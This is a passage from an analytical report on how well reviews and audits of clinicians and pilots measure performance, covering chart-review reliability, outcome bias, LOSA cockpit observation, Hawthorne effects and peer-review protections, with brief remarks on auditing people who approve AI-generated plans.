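To assess a clinician rather than a particular chart, it is usually better to review many charts once each than a few charts many times. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.2 and the hospital has enough reviewer time for 48 reviews. If 16 reviewers read the same three charts, the clinician's average score has about twice the standard error it would have if 48 charts were each reviewed once. Three charts are too few to represent the clinician's work, however accurately they are scored. The hospital would still need to divide the 48 charts among several reviewers so that one harsh reviewer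 did not determine the result.

Bion and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how well 50 records describe a hospital. The reliability of the overall quality rating rose from 0.105 for one record to 0.854 for 50, and that of the error count rose from 0.026 to 0.568. The estimates for 50 records are probably too high, because the formula treats the records as repeated measurements of one quantity, but patients at the same hospital receive care of varying quality.

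The sample was still large enough to show a clear change across the hospitals as a group. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the proportion of admissions with at least one error fell from 27.1 to 22.8 percent, a difference too large for chance to explain easily. However, the reviewers could see the dates on the records, so a belief that care had improved might have influenced their judgments.

### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

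Averaging removes only the mistakes that reviewers make independently. If they all judge a decision more harshly because the patient died, the average will be too harsh.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured this effect with 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

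The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study was injured, so the experiment does not show how reviewers would have rated the same care if no injury had occurred.

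Part of the explanation may be that knowing the outcome changes how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic psychology paper, Fischhoff (2003) reports that people who learned of an outcome thought it had been more likely all along. They also changed their minds about which facts were relevant, even when the outcome they were told was false. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient's appendix ruptured will notice the line in the chart about where the pain moved.

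Outcome bias can increase agreement, because all the reviewers know that the patient died. A high kappa on cases that ended badly is therefore weak evidence of sound judgment. A hospital could show reviewers the record only up to the moment of the decision. It would also have to include some cases that ended well, because reviewers who receive only flagged charts can guess that each one ended badly.

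### When faults are rare

Human reviewers of randomly sampled cases face the same problem of false alarms as the language model that screened hospital visits for drug harms. Suppose 2 percent of cases are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 cases, she would catch 12 of the 20 faulty ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 sound ones. About four in five of her 61 flags would be false.

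In general, if p is the share of faulty cases, s the share of those that she catches and f the share of sound cases that she wrongly flags, the proportion of her flags that are right is:

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

She would also report a fault rate of 6.1 percent, three times the true figure. An auditor who knew her error rates could correct this:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

That gives (0.061 − 0.05) ÷ 0.55, or 2 percent. But the correction is very sensitive to f. If the auditor believed she wrongly flags 4 percent of sound cases, the corrected rate would be 3.8 percent, and at 6 percent it would be 0.2 percent. He would need to test her on a great many sound cases to choose between those answers.

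A second reviewer helps, but the auditor must decide what to do when the two disagree. The table assumes that the second reviewer is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently.

| Rule | Faulty cases caught, out of 20 | Sound cases flagged, out of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 49 | 20 percent |
| Both must flag the case | 7 | 2 | 75 percent |
| Either may flag the case | 17 | 96 | 15 percent |

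Requiring two flags protects the people under review from false accusations but misses almost two-thirds of the faults. Requiring only one catches most of the faults but leaves about 112 flagged cases to sort through. The auditor's choice should depend on whether a flag leads to a second look or counts against the person under review.

These two reviewers would agree on about 90 percent of cases, but their kappa would be only 0.10. If 20 percent of the cases were faulty instead of 2 percent, their kappa would be about 0.36. This is another reason to expect a higher kappa from a board that reads flagged cases than from doctors who read random admissions. An organisation with very few faulty cases should therefore not dismiss its reviewers because of a low kappa alone. It could learn more by testing them on cases with known flaws.

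### What cockpit observers record

A LOSA normally sends one observer on each flight, so there is no second account to compare. Continental Airlines came closest to a comparison in its 2000 audit of 385 flights, when its own pilots made 85 percent of the observations and University of Texas observers helped with the rest. Gunther (2003), in *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reports that Continental's pilots recorded more errors than the university observers did but rated the crews' behaviour similarly.

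The airline's pilots may have noticed more because they knew its procedures better. They may also have been stricter, or happened to observe more difficult flights. Similar average ratings do not show that two observers would have given the same crew the same score.

Different rules about what to record can change the results even more. Dismukes and Berman (2010) set out to record every visible departure from procedure, however minor, in their NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. Berman observed 60 flights at three airlines and counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, 18 percent of them, whereas an earlier analysis of LOSA data had put the figure for errors at 36 percent.

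Dismukes and Berman suggest that their figure may be lower partly because they counted minor deviations that most LOSAs would leave out. Their breakdown shows how large this effect could be.

| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems | 314 | 35 percent |
| Checklists | 194 | 14 percent |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6 percent |
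| All | 899 | 18 percent |

If Berman had recorded only deviations in primary procedures, his figure would have almost matched LOSA's. That does not prove the recording rules caused the difference, because the two studies also covered different crews. But an airline could apparently double its recorded catch rate by telling observers to ignore minor deviations.

Pilots must call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it will level off. Berman recorded 140 late or missing calls, a small lapse that made up about 16 percent of the NASA total. The other pilot can hardly correct a missed call, because he doesn't know his colleague has forgotten until an alert sounds moments later. He may also decide that complaining about every missed call would make the cockpit tense.

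How careless the crews appear also depends on the denominator. They averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, but Dismukes and Berman estimate that the rate per opportunity was probably well under 1 percent. One of the airlines had ten checklists with 197 items to read out or answer, and a pilot could get each item wrong in several ways.

Observers may also miss some kinds of errors more than others. In their review for the French civil aviation authority, Joseph and Moulin discuss a LOSA result in which only 2 percent of recorded errors occurred while crews were taxiing in and parking. They point out that the observer may be tired by then, and that incidents are known to occur in this phase because the pilots are tired too. They also object to calling checklist and automation errors the most frequent, because those errors are easy to see and observers may notice more of them.

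### Whether to ask the pilots

Joseph and Moulin's main objection is that a silent observer cannot know what the pilots understood. A pilot who uses the wrong phrase on the radio may have misspoken, never learned the correct phrase or chosen to ignore it. LOSA's codes put these in different categories, but an observer in the jump seat cannot tell them apart. A crew that does nothing about an error may have missed it, or may have seen that it was harmless and turned to something more urgent. LOSA codes both as a failure to respond.

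The review argues that LOSA treats the pilot as a "black box" that receives threats and produces reactions. It recommends a careful conversation after the flight, in which the observer could check her interpretation and ask about fatigue, priorities and what each pilot thought was happening.

LOSA's designers reply that a debriefing would feel like a line check. They also think pilots' explanations could make the data less objective, and cite psychological research on how memories change after an event. A pilot who forgot a cross-check may sincerely remember deciding to skip it.

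Both sides have good arguments, but they want different things from an audit. Silent observation can show an airline how many crews omit a callout, but not why they omit it. Observers may ask set questions during the cruise, but these are too general to establish what a pilot was thinking when he ignored a particular warning.

### American Airlines' separate interviews

American Airlines has tried to get explanations without questioning the crews it observes. Its Learning and Improvement Team began in 2018 with members drawn from the airline's LOSA observers, according to SKYbrary's *Trailblazers into Safety-II* (2023). Safety-II studies how people succeed in everyday work as well as how they fail. The team's observers look for four abilities, which they call potentials: learning, planning, adapting and coordinating. They record specific examples of each, such as a pilot sharing knowledge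 with a colleague, and note any pressure on the crew.

American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) tests whether observers code the same events in the same way, which LOSA reports seldom do. Four observers independently coded two anonymous flight reports.

| What they coded | All four agreed | At least three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | 52 percent | 100 percent |
| Potential | 48 percent | 87 percent |
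| Specific behaviour | 27 percent | 42 percent |
| Pressure | 30 percent | 57 percent |

The airline considered this level of agreement surprisingly good, given that two of the observers had only two or three months' experience. Agreeing was fairly easy, though, because all four had the same written account. If they had watched the flights themselves, they would also have differed in what they noticed. The two longest-serving members agreed on nearly everything, but they had worked together from the beginning. The physicians who reviewed charts in pairs had also learned to agree with each other.

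The team then wrote a codebook with examples. When new observers trained with it in 2021, the staff who checked their work corrected only about 15 percent of the behaviours they recorded.

The observations also showed that watching a crew can miss things. Learning made up only 7 percent of the recorded behaviours and coordination about half, largely because learning, unlike coordination, happens silently. In 58 percent of cases, the observer saw no pressure that might have prompted the behaviour. The crew may have been thinking ahead, but the observer could not tell why.

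The team therefore also holds private interviews called Shop Talk. An interviewer talks with a randomly chosen pilot for 30 to 60 minutes, usually during scheduled training, and records only the pilot's aircraft type and rank (captain or first officer). One standard question asks about a time when the pilot had to adapt or could not follow procedures exactly. The first interviewers worded their questions differently, which made the answers hard to compare, so the team introduced a common template in January 2021.

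Because nobody has just watched the pilot fly, these interviews avoid the problem that worried LOSA's designers, but they also answer only part of the French objection. They can show why pilots in general skip a step, but not whether the crew on a particular flight understood its situation. Only eight pilots were interviewed in 2019, so the early evidence was also thin.

### Chart-stimulated recall

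In chart-stimulated recall, an assessor asks a doctor to explain her decisions about a particular patient while they look at that patient's record. Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley (2017), in *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*, trace the method to the early 1980s, when assessors began using it to recertify emergency physicians. The record helps the doctor remember, and the assessor can ask about what it leaves out.

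In the invented appendicitis case, the assessor might ask the physician to talk through the first visit, then ask which diagnoses she had considered, why she had not ordered a scan and what would have changed her mind. She might say that she had never thought of appendicitis, which no reviewer could have learned from the chart.

Sinnott and colleagues reviewed eight studies that used the method for research with doctors, mostly in general practice. The interviews revealed reasons for not acting as well as for acting, social influences that the doctors had not written down, and differences between what doctors believed they did and what they did. In one study, an actor visited each of 20 family physicians as a patient. The physicians knew an actor would come, but not who it would be or what complaint they would present. An interviewer then used the chart from that visit to ask each physician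 about their decisions, so all 20 were explaining the same case.

The results depend on who chooses the charts. In some studies doctors picked their own, although two studies kept the topic secret until the interview so that doctors could not prepare. Another covered every patient from half a day's work, so nobody could select favourable cases. Recruitment was often difficult, and in one study only 6 percent of the doctors invited agreed to take part. Doctors may also misremember, or give a sensible reason for a decision they made out of habit.

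Sinnott and her co-authors report that research supports the reliability and validity of chart-stimulated recall for assessing competence, and that the method assesses a doctor's practice more thoroughly than the chart alone. They give no coefficient to compare with the 0.46 that Hofer and colleagues found for diabetes, so the method's reliability is harder to judge than that of ordinary chart review.

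A trial with therapists in Philadelphia shows how researchers can measure agreement between reviewers. Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, recruited 126 therapists from 27 community agencies to compare three ways of checking whether therapists deliver cognitive-behavioural therapy as intended. According to the trial's protocol, *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods*, therapists in the recall group bring the charts of three young clients whose sessions the researchers have recorded. An interviewer asks what they did in each session and scores the answers. An independent evaluator then scores recordings of 20 percent of the interviews.

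Comparing those scores shows whether two people judge the same answers alike, but a different interviewer might have asked better questions and heard different answers. The recordings of the therapy sessions are a stronger check, because the researchers can compare them with what the therapists say they did.

The same kind of interview could help assess people who approve AI-generated plans, since an approval may leave no record beyond a click and a timestamp. An assessor could show an approver a plan she recently approved and ask what she checked, what she expected the plan to do and what would have made her refuse it. If she could not explain the plan even with it in front of her, she probably did not understand it when she approved it. A good explanation would be weaker evidence that she had understood it then, because she might have worked it out during the interview.

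## Protection from punishment and behaviour under observation

Cockpit observers can judge only the behaviour they get to see. LOSA's case for protecting pilots from punishment has four steps.

1. A pilot who thinks an observation could harm his career has a reason to impress the observer.
2. He flies more carefully than usual and follows procedures he would normally skip.
3. The observer records this performance instead of the airline's ordinary practice.
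4. The airline learns nothing about its real weaknesses, so the audit fails.

Promising not to punish pilots can reduce how much they change their behaviour under observation, but it may not eliminate the change. A pilot who doesn't fear punishment may still want the colleague observing him to think well of him.

### What each protection prevents

Each of LOSA's main protections answers a particular suspicion, and each leaves something open.

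| Protection | What a pilot might otherwise suspect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forms carry no names, dates or flight numbers | A manager could look up who was flying | In a small airline, colleagues may recognise the story |
| Crews may refuse | The observation is a compulsory test under another name | Crews with the most to hide may refuse more often |
| Management and the union sign an agreement | Managers will change the rules once they see the results | The agreement does not bind a court or a prosecutor |
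| A trusted party holds the data | Individual forms will reach the chief pilot | Pilots have to trust the data holder |
| The airline does not discipline anyone over the data | The observer's account will become evidence at a hearing | A single breach could destroy the programme |

The FAA also tells airlines to protect observers' identities and to schedule them as passengers or observers, never as part of the operating crew. The crew and the observer can then both see that the jump seat carries no authority over the flight.

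Pilots' unions support LOSA because of these rules. The international pilots' federation counts six of LOSA's ten operating characteristics as protections for pilots (Arroyo-Landero, 2004, *IFALPA's view on LOSA*).

An airline can undermine the protections by running a similar-looking programme alongside them. United Airlines' flight attendants have their own LOSA, which is voluntary and uses colleagues as observers. The company also runs compulsory service checks, which colleagues do not conduct. Neither programme is punitive, but the flight attendants' union, United AFA, insists in *Line Operations Safety Assessment (LOSA) Program versus Service Line Checks* (2021) that the two should never take place on the same flight.

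By 2003 LOSA's developers, Klinect and colleagues, knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over a LOSA observation, in more than 2,200 observed flights. They were describing their own clients, though, and might not have heard of a breach. Their statement is also better evidence that airlines kept the promise not to punish pilots than that pilots believed it. To find out what pilots believe, the developers suggest that, before the audit, someone ask a few at random in the crew room what LOSA is for.

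Klinect, in slides published with Arroyo-Landero's, also reports that pilots refuse observers about once per 100 flights. Such a low rate suggests trust, but a wary pilot might also let the observer in for fear that refusing would look suspicious, and then fly by the book.

The agreement with the union deals only with the employer, so a court might still want the audit's records if an observed crew later had an accident. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) reports that ICAO's member states passed a resolution in September 2004 asking for guidance on national laws to protect safety data. The resolution also asked that these laws leave room for the proper administration of justice, so its supporters did not expect complete immunity.

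### A scale with no numbers on it

A 2003 Continental Airlines slide by Gunther illustrates the behaviour that LOSA is meant to avoid, using a line that runs from "angel" to "normal" performance. Crews behave near the angel end when an FAA inspector is in the cockpit and a little more naturally with the airline's own examiner. Their behaviour is closer to normal in a first LOSA and closer still in a second. A version from 2004 replaces "angel" with "perfect". Klinect drew a similar line that ends with nobody watching.

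These diagrams do not show measurements. Their lines have no units, and neither man gives error rates from both line checks and LOSA at the same airline, which would be the obvious test of the idea. *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality* (Lee and Lee, 2023) also lists the effect of being watched among the influences that earlier studies mention, but the summary does not give its size.

An airline could measure part of the effect of observation by using flight recorder data to compare unstable approaches on observed flights with those on similar unobserved flights. The recorders run whether or not an observer is aboard. However, LOSA forms are anonymous and do not show which flights were observed. A trusted data holder could keep a separate list of observed flights, use it to match them with similar flights, and then destroy it. Even then, the recorders would not show whether a pilot had skipped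 a callout.

If Gunther's diagram is right, a second audit could make an airline look worse even though its crews' unobserved behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose crews omit a certain cross-check on 20 percent of flights when they are alone. In the first audit, half of the crews who would have omitted it do it because someone is watching, so observers record an omission rate of 10 percent. By the second audit, pilots have relaxed, and only a quarter of the crews who would have omitted the check do it because someone is watching. Observers now record a rate of 15 percent.

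Continental's figures moved the other way, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Gunther reports that "protocol" checklist errors fell significantly between the 1996 and 2000 audits, while unintentional ones did not change. Crews could have developed better habits, or they could have taken more care because they were being observed. Observation could reduce only the protocol errors because pilots can choose to read a checklist aloud instead of reciting it from memory, but cannot choose to stop forgetting things.

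### Hand hygiene in and out of sight

Hospitals have better measurements of this effect, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect, because electronic soap and hand-rub dispensers count every use, even when no observer is present.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) describes eight months of such records from two hospital units, where a location system also tracked the hygiene auditors. The researchers could therefore compare dispensers within an auditor's sight with dispensers out of sight at the same moment. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues used electronic counts on two transplant wards in Toronto to find out how long the effect lasts. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo where sensors also counted the times staff should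 have cleaned their hands. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) had a student openly watch two rooms in a German intensive care unit for ten morning sessions, and compared the dispensers' counts with those from mornings when she was absent.

| Hospital | What the sensors measured | Observer present | No observer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
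| Two units, 2014 | Uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 | 2.5 |
| Toronto | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 9.86 | 3.98 | 2.5 |
| São Paulo | Share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands | 70.6 percent | 40.3 percent | 1.8 |
| Germany | Uses per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The São Paulo comparison is the least closely matched of the four, because the unobserved figure covers all 24 hours and staff may behave differently at night. But all the results are in the same direction, and the timing makes other explanations unlikely. In the 2014 data, the rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived. In Toronto, the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, it stopped at once, so staff had not formed a lasting habit from being watched.

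Rahe and colleagues estimate that the 70 percent compliance their student recorded corresponds to about 53 percent when nobody is watching. They reduce the recorded figure by 24 percent, but their own counts fell by a third, from 3.9 uses to 2.6, which would put the true figure nearer 47 percent. Both calculations assume that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on unobserved mornings as on observed ones.

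The observer's standing also seems to matter. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80 to 85 percent over the years in the same unit where the student recorded 70. This comparison is the closest thing to a measured version of Continental's scale, although the two observers worked at different times and may have counted differently.

In the German study, staff behaved differently under observation even though the researchers collected nothing that identified them and the student was hardly in a position to punish anyone. This suggests that fear of punishment explains only part of the effect, so anonymity may not remove it entirely. The study is not a full test of LOSA's protections, because the staff had neither a union agreement nor LOSA's right to refuse.

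How much an observer changes behaviour probably depends on the task. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that influence the effect: many opportunities to comply, low initial compliance, and ease of complying. A pilot who is being watched can make a callout he would otherwise skip as easily as a nurse can press a dispenser, but being watched won't make him better at landing in a crosswind. If the same conditions apply in the cockpit, LOSA will understate skipped callouts and checklists more than it does poor flying.

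### Observed crews still make mistakes

Crews still deviate from procedures when they are being observed. On the 60 flights that Berman observed for NASA, crews made between one and 38 deviations per flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Klinect lists things that crews have done in front of LOSA observers, including talking on a mobile phone while taxiing out and offering the observer a cigarette in the cockpit. He accepts that observers affect behaviour and describes LOSA's results as "underestimates" of what normally happens.

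The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. An underestimate can still be useful, depending on the result. A high recorded error rate is alarming because the true rate is probably higher, but if the recorded rate is 2 percent, the true rate might be 2 percent or several times that. The airline should also be careful about ranking its problems, because the steps that are easiest to perform for the observer's benefit will look better than they are.

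A gap between watched and unwatched behaviour can be informative. Rahe and his co-authors point out that staff who clean their hands correctly when watched already know how to do it, so more training is unlikely to help. By the same reasoning, if pilots make every callout on a line check but omit some during a LOSA, the airline would do better to find out what gets in the way than to teach the callouts again.

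### Medicine shields the review, not the doctor

Chart review takes place after the event, so there is no observer at the bedside to change how the doctor behaves. The doctor can still write her notes with the reviewer in mind. In the invented appendicitis case, the committee sent the physician a letter about documentation. She will probably record every repeat examination from now on, whether or not she examines patients more carefully.

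A hospital cannot give a doctor under review the anonymity that LOSA gives pilots, because a committee deciding whether she should keep operating has to know who she is. American law protects the review instead.

The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects the people who carry it out. Suppose a hospital restricts a surgeon's privileges and she sues. The hospital and the colleagues who took part generally owe her no damages if they meet four conditions:

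- they reasonably believed that they were acting to improve care;
- they made a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- they gave her fair notice and a hearing;
- they reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the surgeon shows otherwise. The act also set up a national data bank, to which hospitals must report any restriction on a surgeon's privileges that lasts more than 30 days. Other hospitals must check it before they grant the surgeon privileges.

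State laws commonly keep peer review records out of malpractice trials. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added federal protection for reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, which collect and study them. A patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical record, but usually not what the hospital told the organisation about it.

LOSA protects the pilot under observation from his employer, whereas the 1986 act protects reviewers from the doctor they criticise, and the confidentiality laws protect the hospital's discussions from patients' lawyers. Reviewers therefore have less reason to hold back, but the doctor under review has as much to fear as before and as much reason to make the records look good.

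Florida's voters rejected much of the secrecy in November 2004, when about 81 percent of them approved a constitutional amendment that lets patients see a hospital's or doctor's records of adverse medical incidents, including those that a peer-review committee has examined. The state's supreme court ruled in 2008 that the right covered records from before the amendment, and in 2017 that the federal act of 2005 did not override it.

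Supporters of confidentiality predict that doctors will stop criticising one another if patients can read what they write. A researcher could test this by comparing how often Florida's committees found fault with care before and after the amendment, using committees in other states as a control.

### Reviews as weapons against rivals

Reviewers often compete with the people they review. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership at the town's main clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in proceedings to end his privileges at the only hospital in town. He sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which was tripled under that law. An appeals court set the verdict aside, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Patrick v. Burget* in 1988.

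Congress passed the 1986 act while the case was still under appeal, partly because it feared that such verdicts would deter doctors from reviewing one another. The act led to a different outcome in a later case. A Dallas hospital had restricted the privileges of a cardiologist, Lawrence Poliner, after other doctors raised concerns about his work. A committee of cardiologists read 44 of his cases and found substandard care in more than half. Poliner argued that competitors had wanted him out, and in 2004 a jury awarded him about $366 million. The trial judge reduced the award, and in 2008 a federal appeals court overturned it. The court held that bad motives do not remove the act's immunity if the reviewers' actions were objectively reasonable.

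Critics call a review with a hidden motive "sham peer review". Courts have trouble recognising one, because even honest reviewers often disagree about whether a colleague was negligent and judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. A rival who picks charts with bad outcomes can therefore write criticisms that look reasonable. Sending the charts to outside reviewers, without names and mixed with charts from other doctors, would be a better safeguard than trying to work out the reviewers' motives afterwards.

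### Radiologists replace scores with lessons

Radiology has tried both ways of treating the doctor under review. In 2002, the American College of Radiology launched a scoring programme called RADPEER. Radiologists normally compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, and while they do this, RADPEER has them score the colleague who read the earlier scans. On the current scale, a 1 means the radiologist agrees with the earlier report, a 2 means the colleague understandably missed something, and a 3 means the colleague should usually have got it right.

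This is an easy way to collect reviews, but a radiologist who gives a 3 is criticizing someone she may work with every day, and hospitals can use the scores to evaluate their doctors. She can avoid the awkwardness by recording a 1, or by mentioning the mistake privately and recording nothing. The hospital then learns very little from its good average score.

Some departments have therefore moved to peer learning, which has no scores. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches and mistakes. A coordinator privately tells the radiologist involved, and the group discusses the case without naming him.

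Lane Donnelly and colleagues at Texas Children's Hospital reported in 2018 on the first 16 months after their department made this change. Radiologists reviewed about 12,200 cases and found lessons in 1,140 of them. About 4 percent of randomly chosen cases contained a lesson, compared with 96 percent of those that someone had submitted. By these figures, around 700 submitted cases, some 6 percent of the total, supplied about three-fifths of the lessons. Monthly submissions rose during the period, and the radiologists described the new system as positive and non-punitive.

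The rise in submissions is consistent with colleagues becoming more willing to discuss mistakes, although novelty and encouragement from managers could also have caused it. The gap between 4 and 96 percent is not evidence that dropping the scores improved anything, because it compares two ways of finding cases within the new system. Like other flagged cases, submissions cannot show how often radiologists make mistakes or which radiologists make the most, so a department that relies on them needs another way to judge individuals.

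### What passengers and patients are owed

Nobody can identify a dangerous pilot from anonymous data, and LOSA's results suggest that some crews are much more dangerous than others. Robert Helmreich, Klinect and Ashleigh Merritt gave figures for 1,310 US airline flights on a slide headed "Cowboys among us", in the same collection as Arroyo-Landero's presentation.

| Average per flight | 66 flights with an unstable approach | 1,244 flights with a stable approach |
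|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Mismanaged errors | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Violations | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Part of the difference comes from how the categories are defined, since unstable approaches often result from mismanaged errors. But violations were also almost five times as common on these flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a similar pattern in LOSA's wider archive, where crews that deliberately broke more rules also mismanaged more threats and errors, although they faced about the same number of threats.

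An observer may watch a captain repeatedly ignore procedures and land from an approach he should have abandoned. She records this without his name, and he flies again the next day. His passengers can object that they had no part in the agreement protecting him, which the airline made with the union. Patients have a similar complaint when a hospital knows a surgeon's results are poor and the law lets it keep its discussions secret.

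Defenders of LOSA reply that the observer will speak up if the flight is in serious and immediate danger. This protects the passengers on board but not those on the captain's next flight.

They also point out that airlines have other ways to judge individuals, such as line checks and simulator tests. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for LOSA. If pilots follow procedures when an examiner is watching, a line check will catch a pilot who lacks the skill to fly well, but not one who can fly well and usually doesn't bother. Flight-data monitoring and reports from colleagues are more likely to catch the second pilot, if the airline's agreements allow it to act on that information.

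A third reply is "just culture", the principle that an organisation should punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. Air New Zealand introduced it after its first LOSA, in 1998, revealed problems of trust between pilots and managers. As a rule for the whole airline, it answers much of the objection. But LOSA itself does not follow this principle, because it protects all crews, including those coded for deliberate rule-breaking.

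The most persuasive reply is that the airline loses very little by granting immunity. Without it, the reckless captain would have refused the observer or behaved himself for one flight, and the airline would have had no evidence against him. Finding the "cowboys" would not solve most of the problem either. The 66 flights with unstable approaches account for only about a fifth of the violations in the table, because there were so many more of the other flights.

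This reply is weaker in medicine. A patient's chart exists whether or not anyone promises the doctor immunity, so keeping the review secret withholds a judgment on evidence the hospital already has. Audits of people who approve AI-generated plans could resemble either case, depending on the evidence they use. An observer who sits beside an approver sees things that no log records, but probably needs LOSA's protections to see normal behaviour. The plan and the decision are on file regardless, so an organisation that promised never to act on them would give up more than an airline does.

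### When the protections fail

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO warned that pilots' acceptance of LOSA would probably be lost "forever" if an airline used an observation to discipline a pilot. The clearest breakdown of this kind came in the airlines' voluntary reporting schemes, the Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides how to handle each report, and pilots are largely protected from punishment over the reports it accepts.

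American Airlines pioneered these programmes in the 1990s. Its pilots' programme lapsed in October 2008 because the airline and the union could not agree on how far the airline could still discipline pilots over events they had reported. Pilots' programmes at Delta and Comair also stopped around the same time.

An airline in this position loses its pilots' goodwill. It also stops hearing about mistakes that left no trace in the flight data, and it cannot tell how many it is missing. Joint sponsorship is supposed to create trust, but it also lets either side end the programme, and a union or management may be tempted to do so during a wider dispute.

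The damage at American was not permanent, and the two sides reached a new agreement in 2009. Continental had no such crisis, and its pilots became more willing to be observed over time. Gunther told the Flight Safety Foundation that they at first accepted observers because they were promised no punishment. In later audits, most welcomed the observers because they had seen the airline fix problems found in earlier audits.

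## What changed after the audits

Continental's pilots came to welcome observers because they had seen the airline act on what earlier observers reported. It is harder to establish whether those actions made flying safer. The best-known evidence is a comparison of the airline's own audits in 1996 and 2000.

### Continental, 1996 to 2000

The 1996 audit found problems with checklists at Continental. It also found that the airline had no clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach, which could explain why so many approaches were unstable. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that Continental responded by setting up committees drawn from flight operations, ground operations, training and safety, and by sending every pilot on a one-day course in threat and error management. Trainers showed the pilots the audit's findings and had them work out the reasons.

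Between June and September 2000, observers watched 358 crews on 385 flights. Klinect and colleagues quote a 2002 article by Gunther that reports a 70 percent fall since 1996 in "non-conforming" approaches, those that did not meet the criteria for a stable approach, along with better use of checklists and better crew performance overall. The quoted passage gives no underlying rates, so the fall could have been from 30 percent of flights to 9 percent, or from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, which would affect far fewer flights.

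Among checklist errors, only deliberate shortcuts became less common, and some other findings were worse than before. Gunther reports that pilots had become less satisfied with their checklists since 1996, because Boeing 737 crews disliked a recently shortened version. Pilots' belief that stress did not affect them had been declining until 1999 but rose substantially in 2000, and the airline could not tell whether the rise reflected justified confidence or overconfidence. Crews also mishandled minor malfunctions that they routinely handled well in the simulator. Sometimes both pilots worked on the fault and neither flew the aircraft. Unstable approaches remained on the airline's list of targets after the second audit.

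The two audits may also have covered different parts of the airline. The Flight Safety Foundation calls the 2000 audit the first systemwide LOSA based on threat and error management, but the developers date the first such LOSA to 1996. Both accounts could be right if the 1996 audit covered only some of Continental's operations. In that case, part of the improvement could be due to a different mix of routes and aircraft.

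### Where the other percentages come from

Accounts of LOSA also cite a 62 percent fall in unstable approaches and a 40 percent fall in checklist errors. These figures come from a different comparison, reported in ICAO's 2002 manual.

| Source | Audits compared | Unstable approaches | Checklist errors | Share of errors that crews trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunther | Continental, 1996 and 2000 | Down 70 percent | Deliberate ones down, unintentional ones unchanged | Not given |
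| ICAO | An unnamed pioneer of LOSA, 1996 and 1998 | 34.2 to 13.1 percent, down 62 percent | 25 to 15 percent, down 40 percent | 15 to 55 percent |
| Flight Safety Foundation | An unnamed US airline, three years apart | Down 70 percent, counting only those continued below 1,000 feet | Not given | Doubled |

The airline ICAO describes is probably Continental, since it began auditing in 1996 and set up committees to deal with the findings. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Continental ran a smaller audit in 1998, limited to its South American operations. If the 1998 figures came from that audit, the comparison is between flights into mountainous South American airports and whatever flights Continental observed in 1996.

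ICAO's figures come from only 100 flight segments. If each audit had covered 50, chance could easily explain the fall in checklist errors but not the fall in unstable approaches. The definition of an unstable approach also changed. ICAO describes the 1998 criteria as more stringent, which would make the true improvement larger than 62 percent. But it also reports that the airline had replaced its "perfect approach" standard with defined tolerances, which sounds more lenient.

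This measure depends heavily on definitions. The 34.2 percent in 1996 is about seven times the 5 percent that Merritt and Klinect give for later audits in the LOSA archive. Continental's approaches are unlikely to have been seven times worse than other airlines', so the 1996 audit probably used a much broader definition.

The airline's flight-data monitoring showed a similar decline in unstable approaches for 1998. Pilots do not change how they fly for a flight recorder, as they might for an auditor, so this data makes the improvement more credible than the audits alone do. It does not show what caused the decline.

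### Three audits at IranAir

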